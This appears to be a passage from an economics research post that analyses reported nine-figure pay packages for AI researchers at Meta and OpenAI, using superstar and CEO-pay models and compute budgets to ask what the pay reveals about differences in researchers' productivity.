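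A $1.5 million bonus that covered two years would add $750,000 a year, about 1% of Deitke's reported average. This comparison somewhat understates OpenAI's pay, because the bonus came on top of a salary and any shares the employee already held, whereas Deitke's figure covers his whole package. Still, it suggests a company could respond to nine-figure offers to a few people with much smaller payments to many.

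### Ordinary pay

Meta's research scientists typically earned between $305,000 and $581,000 a year in 2025, with a median of about $400,000, according to Fortune. Deitke's reported package was worth about 156 times that median per year. It would have paid him nearly as much per year as the $63 million that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, received in 2024. Even the smallest offer that Newcomer's sources described, $2 million a year, was five times the median.

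In May 2026, Epoch AI gave rough pay figures for AI researchers. Postdocs, researchers on temporary university contracts, earn about $50,000 a year. Most researchers at leading companies earn around a million dollars, and star researchers earn more than $30 million. A star therefore earns roughly 30 times as much as an ordinary colleague and 600 times as much as a postdoc.

Epoch AI calls these ballpark estimates, and the data behind them vary in quality. The postdoc figure uses National Science Foundation data. The figure for professors, who earn more than postdocs but less than company researchers, comes from a 2024 survey of computer scientists. For company researchers, Epoch AI uses Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay, and treats mid-level OpenAI researchers as typical. The figure for star researchers comes from news reports, so it can't independently confirm the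 pay packages in the news.

### Twenty years of earnings records

Much better data exist for the years before 2022. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links academic papers to the earnings records that American employers file with the states for unemployment insurance. It follows 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, counting someone as an AI researcher if more of their papers are in AI or a closely related field, such as data science, than in any other field.

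The table shows how much a researcher had to earn to be in the top 1% or top 10%, in 2015 dollars.

| Group | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, top 1% | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
| Industry, top 10% | $236,000 | $517,000 |
| Universities, top 1% | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Universities, top 10% | $184,000 | $186,000 |

In industry, the earnings thresholds for the top 1% and the top 10% both rose, but the top 1% threshold rose faster, from 2.5 times the top 10% threshold in 2001 to 3.75 times in 2021. Typical pay was far lower, averaging $158,000 for men and $113,000 for women doing AI research in industry between 2011 and 2021. Akcigit and colleagues average the logarithms of earnings, which limits the effect of a few very large salaries, so these averages are probably close to the median.

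The pay gap between the top 1% in industry and the top 1% in universities grew fivefold among AI researchers, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, compared with 75% among scientists in general. AI researchers who left a university for industry ended up earning 63% more than similar researchers who moved between universities, compared with 23% more for all scientists.

The records end in 2021, before the boom that followed ChatGPT, and exclude engineers who never published a paper. Their totals include vested shares and exercised options, but not unexercised options or any later rise in the value of shares. Akcigit and colleagues therefore think their figures for the top 1% in industry are somewhat too low.

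News reports about the best-paid researchers haven't always exaggerated. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts top pay in 2017 at up to $500,000, but according to the records, 1% of AI researchers in industry were already earning more than $595,000 in 2001.

Extrapolating the 2021 figures upwards gives a rough idea of how unusual the 2025 packages were. About 22,500 of the researchers worked in industry around 2020. A lognormal curve through the two industry thresholds implies that the best-paid of them earned about $15 million a year, while a power law implies about $43 million. Deitke's $62.5 million a year is worth about $46 million in 2015 dollars, which is roughly what the top person already earned in 2021 under the power law, but three times as much under the lognormal. Two thresholds are too few to tell which curve is better. Under the lognormal, the spread of log earnings is 1.27,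 three times the 0.42 used for research taste in the AI Futures Model.

### What became of the 2025 hires

Pang, who ran the computing infrastructure for Meta's Superintelligence Labs, left after about seven months. In February 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team* relayed a report that OpenAI had pursued him for months. If his $200 million had accrued evenly over four years, he would have earned about $29 million by the time he left and given up the other $171 million. His actual earnings could have been higher or lower, depending on the milestones and how much Meta paid upfront.

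Tulloch changed his mind and joined Meta in late 2025, on terms that neither side has made public. He left in September 2026. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that he delayed leaving until the company launched Muse, a family of open-source models with an AI assistant. Gizmodo's *Andrew Tulloch, Poster Child for Out-of-Control AI Spending, Reportedly Quits Meta* describes Muse as a system for the general public that can write code and operate a computer. Tulloch stayed for about ten months, so even if his final package resembled the six-year one reported in the *Journal*, he worked for only a small part of that period.

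Wang was still running Superintelligence Labs in late 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control*. These three careers can't be used to estimate a retention rate, because journalists write about departures far more often than about people who keep their jobs. The launch of Muse also doesn't show what Meta would have released without its expensive recruits.

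Leading researchers were still changing companies in 2026. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reported in August that Metz had joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Metz had returned to OpenAI earlier that year after a period at Thinking Machines Lab. But the nine-figure packages described here all date from 2025, and his hiring alone doesn't show whether Meta was still willing to pay that much.

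## What the pay packages show about productivity

In April 2025, before Meta made its offers, Kokotajlo and Lifland cited salary differences as evidence of a large gap in research taste. They also noted that salaries spread out further above the median than below it, and inferred that the best researcher is further from the median than the worst one is. They cited the high pay of top researchers in response to critics who say that compute matters far more than the people who use it.

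The mid-2025 pay packages look like much stronger evidence of the same kind. If pay were proportional to output, Matt Deitke, who reportedly gets $62.5 million a year, would do the work of 156 median research scientists at Meta. In the AI Futures Model, by comparison, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has only 3.7 times the median research taste.

Pay is proportional to output when an employer can buy the same output from anyone. A company that pays typists by the page doesn't care whether ten pages come from one typist or ten, so a typist who is twice as fast earns twice as much. The timing of the packages is one reason to doubt that AI research works like this. Researchers' abilities hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but top pay jumped, so pay can't have matched the gap in ability both before and after. In 2021, 1% of AI researchers in industry already earned at least $1.94 million,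 about twelve times typical pay. Freethink's *Silicon Valley has entered its superstar engineer era* therefore exaggerates when it says that no engineer earned ten times as much as others before the boom, however good they were, but nine-figure packages were new.

### Small advantages in large markets

In 1981, the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in ability can produce very large differences in pay. This superstar effect requires that one person's work can reach a large market and that quantity can't replace quality. The Minneapolis Fed illustrates both conditions with singers. Enrico Caruso's voice could reach a large market once people could buy recordings, and a series of mediocre singers doesn't add up to one great performance.

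Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the modern example of Taylor Swift, who earned roughly $60–70 million from Spotify in 2025, while several other extremely popular acts earned $5–25 million. It is debatable whether she is that much better. Across the economy, the spread of pay within an occupation also depends on how many people a worker can reach at once. Actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times the median for their occupation, while truck drivers at the same percentile, who can serve only one client at a time, earn 1.4 times the median for theirs.

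Ho thinks AI research meets both conditions. ChatGPT serves almost a billion people with a handful of models, so one researcher's improvement can reach all of them. Because chips limit how many experiments a laboratory can run, two very good researchers can't replace one with a better sense of which experiments are worth running. A researcher twice as good as the median could therefore earn far more than twice as much, so a 100-fold gap in pay doesn't necessarily mean a 100-fold gap in quality.

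In Ho's example, the superstar gets three insights from ten large experiments and the very good researcher gets two. If the ten experiments cost $1 billion in total, the very good researcher's insights cost $500 million each, so the laboratory might pay the superstar up to $500 million for a third insight. That is 500 times the pay of a colleague who earns $1 million, for someone who is 1.5 times as productive.

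Perri (2014) argues in *Substitution and superstars* that Rosen's model doesn't strictly require the second condition. Earnings can rise faster than talent simply because more talented people produce more. Something similar could happen in a laboratory that gives its better researchers more chips. AI 2027's estimate of how compute affects researchers' pace implies that output rises with compute to the power 0.4. To get the most research from its chips, a laboratory would give a researcher twice as good as a colleague 3.2 times as many chips, and that researcher would produce 3.2 times as much. On these assumptions, a 156-fold difference in output would require only a 21-fold difference in ability, even if enough ordinary researchers together could do the same work.

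### Matching the best people to the largest companies

Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, built a model that uses pay to estimate differences in talent. It ranks companies by size and chief executives (CEOs) by talent, with number 1 at the top. A CEO with talent T adds C · S · T to the value of a company of size S, where C is a constant. Since a larger company gains more from the same talent, it can outbid smaller ones. The best CEO therefore runs the largest company, the second best runs the second largest, and so on. If w(n) is the pay of CEO number n, a dash marks the rate of change with rank, and the effect of talent is proportional to company size, then:

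w′(n) = C · S(n) · T′(n)

In words, a slightly better CEO costs a company exactly as much more as the extra talent is worth to it.

Gabaix and Landier assume that the size of the nth largest company is proportional to 1/n, which fits large American companies fairly well. Talent can't be observed directly, so they use extreme value theory, the mathematics of the highest values in a distribution, which gives a general formula for how the difference in talent between one rank and the next changes near the top. They set the formula's one free parameter using the fact that CEO pay rises with roughly the cube root of company size. Pay is then proportional to n^(−1/3), so the top CEO earns 250^(1/3), or 6.3, times as much as the 250th.

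The differences in talent behind CEO pay are tiny. In 2004, the median company among the 500 largest was worth $25 billion, and the median pay among the 500 best-paid CEOs was $8.3 million. If the 250th-largest company could replace its CEO with the best one for a year at no extra cost, its value would rise by 0.016%, or about $4 million.

The exact figure depends on a stylised distribution of company sizes, which would make the largest company worth more than $6 trillion, far more than any real company in 2004. But a simpler argument leads to a similar conclusion. Gabaix's *CEOs and the economics of superstars* (2022) explains that a CEO who could raise the value of a $25 billion company by 1% would be worth $250 million to it. Companies of that size paid their CEOs about $8 million, so their boards can't have expected a better CEO to make anything like a 1% difference.

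Gabaix and Landier's model defines talent as the market's estimate of it, which relies on noisy signs such as past performance. They expect true talent to vary more than these estimates. AI companies may fail to recognise some of their best researchers, in which case pay differences would understate the real gap in talent.

The evidence for the model is mixed. CEO pay and the value of large companies both rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003, as the model predicts. But executive pay barely changed from 1936 to 1970, and Gabaix and Landier don't explain why. Some economists argue that CEOs earn so much because they can influence their own boards. That objection applies less to AI researchers, who have to persuade someone else to pay them.

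### The price of a 1% gain

For AI researchers, a laboratory's compute budget can take the place of company size. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on experiment compute. A researcher who makes all of it 1% more productive is worth as much as another $100 million of compute, so the laboratory could rationally pay up to $100 million a year. If the next-highest bidder has half as much compute, it would pay up to $50 million, and the salary should fall between those amounts.

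Few researchers affect every experiment. If someone directs a share s of the compute and gets G times as much out of it as the person the laboratory would otherwise use, the most the laboratory should pay on top of the usual salary is:

premium = s · (G − 1) · K

If K, the yearly spending on experiment compute, is $10 billion, a researcher who directs 5% of it and is 20% better than the replacement is worth an extra $100 million a year. The replacement need not be a median researcher, so the premium could reflect a narrow lead over a runner-up who is also far better than the median.

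The $100 million figure is also for making compute work 1% better, which is different from making research 1% faster. If research output rises with compute to the power 0.4, a laboratory would need 2.5% more chips to speed up research by 1%, which would cost $250 million.

Actual compute budgets give similar results. According to news reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute (spread over several years) in 2024. Epoch AI finds that final training runs take only a small share of such spending, so most of the roughly $4 billion total went to experiments. A researcher paid $62.5 million a year would have had to make this compute 1.6% more productive to be worth the money.

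According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The table assumes that research and training still take 69% of the total, as in 2024.

| Research and training compute | Yearly spending | Gain that would justify $62.5 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4 billion | 1.6% |
| Round figure from the example | $10 billion | 0.6% |
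| OpenAI, 2025 | $11 billion | 0.5% |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $34 billion | 0.2% |

The 2025 estimate is at least consistent with OpenAI's accounts. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the company spent about $19 billion on research and development that year. That figure covers more than compute, so it could include both $11 billion of chips and researchers' pay.

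At Anthropic, compute spending has grown even faster. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures cover all uses, not just research. A $62.5 million salary would have equalled 14% of this spending in 2023, but only 0.16% at the annualized third-quarter 2026 rate. Paying one person that much could therefore have become affordable within three years even if no one had become a better researcher.

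In *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M* (2025), Andrew Ng, who once led a team that scaled up AI systems, writes that a typical software start-up might spend 70–80% of its money on salaries, while companies that train large models spend mostly on hardware. Meta planned $66–72 billion of capital spending in 2025, including data centres, and Ng thinks it reasonable to spend a few billion more on the people who make sure the hardware is used well. He compares Meta to Netflix, which spends $18 billion a year on films and shows and can easily pay its 14,000 employees above the market rate. Foxconn, a manufacturer with more than a million workers, has to control wages much more tightly.

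Ng's argument explains how Meta could afford the packages, but it is weaker at explaining why a few people got so much. He suggests spending a tenth as much on salaries as on hardware. A tenth of Meta's capital budget, about $7 billion, would pay for 110 packages like Deitke's or for more than 17,000 median research scientists. Meta would prefer the 110 packages only if it believed that the best people get much more out of the chips. But pay is weaker evidence of productivity when salaries are small relative to hardware spending, because the company has less reason to check whether each person is worth the money.

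### What else Meta may have bought

Takeoff forecasters want to know what a company would gain from an AI with a top researcher's judgement, but Meta may have paid for several things that such an AI wouldn't provide.

Meta may also have been paying for knowledge of a competitor's work. Epoch AI and Ng both point out that top researchers remember the results of expensive experiments that other companies haven't run. If a recruit's memory saved Meta from repeating 1% of a $10 billion experiment programme, that would be worth $100 million, the same as a 1% gain from better taste. This benefit comes only once and fades as methods change. Seven of 11 recruits on a list that Alexandr Wang posted in mid-2025 had worked at OpenAI, according to a Washington Post article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. That is consistent with Meta buying secrets, but equally consistent with OpenAI having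 many of the best researchers.

Some recruits were also managers, and a good manager can be valuable without having exceptional research taste. Gabaix and Landier extend their model to executives below the CEO and find that a job with an eighth of the CEO's effect on the company pays half as much as the CEO's, because a larger role justifies hiring a more talented person. Two researchers' pay may therefore differ because one leads 200 people and the other leads nobody.

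A company may also pay to weaken a competitor. In a race between two companies, hiring away someone who speeds up either side by 1% changes the gap between them by about 2%, so the winning bid could be twice what the person's work is worth. Freethink compares the AI labour market to finance and film, where employers sometimes pay people not to work for anyone else. Financial firms keep some departing staff on the payroll so they can't take secrets to a new employer, and film studios sign exclusive contracts with stars they may not be using.

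Amy Anton, a recruiter who used to hire for Google DeepMind, told the Post that a big name draws other people to a company much as a star quarterback draws players to a team. But she also warned that public bidding for stars can make existing staff feel undervalued, and that Meta might have trouble keeping people. A company that expected both effects would raise its offer to a star for the recruits they might attract and lower it for the expected harm to morale and retention.

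The value of winning the race may matter more than any of these. Ho notes that automating much of human labour could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. Even if winning were worth only $1 trillion in total, raising a company's chance of winning by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $100 million. Ho compares this to high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society. In both cases, the spending reflects how much the buyer gains by being ahead, which can far exceed what the improvement is worth to everyone else.

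Finally, Meta may have paid too much. Sports teams and film studios can estimate how many tickets a star will sell, but Freethink points out that AI companies have no similar formula for valuing a researcher. Suppose five companies bid for a researcher, and each company's estimate of the researcher's value is typically off by a factor of two. If they all bid up to their estimates, the winner will pay roughly the second-highest estimate, which will typically be about 40% too high. Experienced bidders lower their offers to allow for this, but in 2025 nobody had much experience bidding for AI researchers at these prices.

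One company's high offers can also raise pay elsewhere. In Gabaix and Landier's model, if 10% of companies decide to pay twice as much as similar companies, pay doubles everywhere because the others have to compete for the same people. If one company in five does so, pay rises 4.6-fold. The model assumes a large number of companies, so it is only a rough guide to a market with about five leading laboratories. OpenAI's reported retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million also suggest that most staff got much less than a 4.6-fold raise, though stars with offers from several companies might have got one that large.

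### Three possible gaps

How much the packages reveal about productivity depends on how likely they would be if the best researchers were 1.1, 3 or 10 times as good as their replacements. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on experiment compute and pays its best researchers half the value of their advantage. A researcher who directs 1% of the compute would then get a premium of $5 million if they were 1.1 times as good as a replacement, $100 million if 3 times as good, and $450 million if 10 times as good.

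Real pay could be several times higher or lower than this. Deitke's reported offer doubled after he turned down the first one, although his ability presumably hadn't changed. The share of compute that a star directs could be a factor of five above or below 1%. Secrets, bargaining and mistaken bids could each change pay by a factor of two. Together, these uncertainties give a standard deviation on a log scale equal to a factor of about seven in either direction.

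The table starts with equal odds on the three gaps and shows how a premium of $62.5 million changes them.

| Compute the star is assumed to direct | Probability of 1.1x | Probability of 3x | Probability of 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (an equal share among 1,000 researchers) | 3% | 38% | 59% |
| 1% | 22% | 49% | 30% |
| 10% | 69% | 25% | 6% |

With the middle assumption, the observed pay is about twice as likely under a 3x gap as under a 1.1x gap, and 1.6 times as likely as under a 10x gap, which is weak evidence for the 3x gap. The other two rows give stronger evidence, but the pay suggests a tiny advantage over the replacement if the star directs a tenth of the compute and a very large one if the star directs only an equal share. No company has published how much compute its stars direct, so the conclusion depends on the assumed share.

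More news reports would hardly help, because they would leave the same things unknown. If Meta's managers were too optimistic about talent in general, all their offers would be too high. Journalists also report the largest packages, which are the most likely to reflect a leadership role, knowledge of an unusual secret or a mistake.

Cunningham and colleagues reason that spending on an input shows how much it contributes, but this has limited use for individual researchers. A researcher's pay at best shows their advantage over other researchers multiplied by the amount of compute they direct and the value of that compute, whereas forecasters need to know the advantage alone.

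### One star or 156 scientists

Meta could have spent what it reportedly offered Deitke on 156 more research scientists at its own median pay, or on about 60 people at a million dollars a year, which is typical of leading AI companies. It evidently believed that those hires would have been less useful than Deitke, and other employers who made such offers evidently made the same judgment. This belief is the clearest thing that can be inferred from the packages. It counts against models that treat researchers as interchangeable, and it fits the AI Futures Model's assumption that research taste multiplies what a laboratory gets from its experiments.

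But the belief could be wrong, and it may not be about taste. Companies may also be paying for a competitor's secrets or an experienced leader, which a crowd of ordinary researchers can't replace. Avi Goldfarb, an economist quoted in the same Post article, said that someone who raised Meta's 2024 profit of $62.4 billion by 10% would be underpaid at $100 million. But because nobody knows how transformative AI will be, he said, it isn't clear whether the recruits are overpaid or underpaid.

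The three conclusions that Kokotajlo and Lifland drew from pay therefore aren't equally sound. Their reply to critics who think only compute matters is the most defensible, since companies that agreed with the critics would have spent the money on chips. But the premium grows with the compute budget, so very high pay also reflects how much compute matters. The inference that ability varies more above the median than below it is weaker, because the superstar effect stretches pay at the top even when ability is distributed symmetrically. As for the size of the gap, the packages barely narrow the range of plausible values.

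Ho doubts that the superstar effect is decisive for people who already believe in an intelligence explosion. He is probably right about AI 2027, since most of its speed comes from running many fast copies, and its taste gap comes from a survey. The gap matters more in the AI Futures Model, whose original median case was close to a taste-only singularity. But that model's figure of 3.7 for the gap also rests mainly on surveys, so discounting the pay evidence removes some support for the number without suggesting a different one.

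### Pay data that would say more

The most useful addition to the pay data would be the amount of compute each researcher directs. Suppose two researchers do similar jobs, each directs 2% of a $10 billion compute budget, and neither brings secrets from other companies, but one earns $20 million more. If companies pay researchers the full value of their advantage, the better-paid one gets 10% more out of each chip. If they pay half the value, the difference is 20%. A company could make this comparison from its own payroll and computing records without publishing anyone's name.

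An economist could separate the value of researchers' secrets from the value of their skill by comparing offers to researchers who have just left a competitor with offers to equally accomplished people who left a year earlier. The second group's secrets would be largely out of date, but their taste would have aged much less, unless taste ages as quickly as Oly Sourbut suggested. AI companies would create this comparison if they adopted the paid waiting periods common in finance. Offers from losing bidders would also help, because they show what a researcher was worth to companies that didn't overpay.

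Changes in compute would test the superstar effect itself. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat ran a similar test on CEOs, using data from after the original study. Company values fell by 17% between 2007 and 2009, and CEO pay fell by 28%. Over the next two years, values rose by 19% and pay by 22%. Pay moved with company value in both directions, although the talent of the people at the top is unlikely to have changed that much.

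Applied to AI researchers, the CEO model predicts that if every laboratory's compute triples, pay for people of the same rank should triple too. If only one laboratory's compute triples, that laboratory should pay just 1.4 times as much (the cube root of three), because its competitors' bids haven't changed. If pay simply reflected ability, it wouldn't rise in either case. According to Epoch AI, compute spending has recently grown about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, so under the CEO model, new offers to researchers of similar standing should be at least three times as large in 2026 as in 2025. If they are no larger, the most likely explanations would be that Meta overpaid in 2025 or that it was buying something it needed only once.
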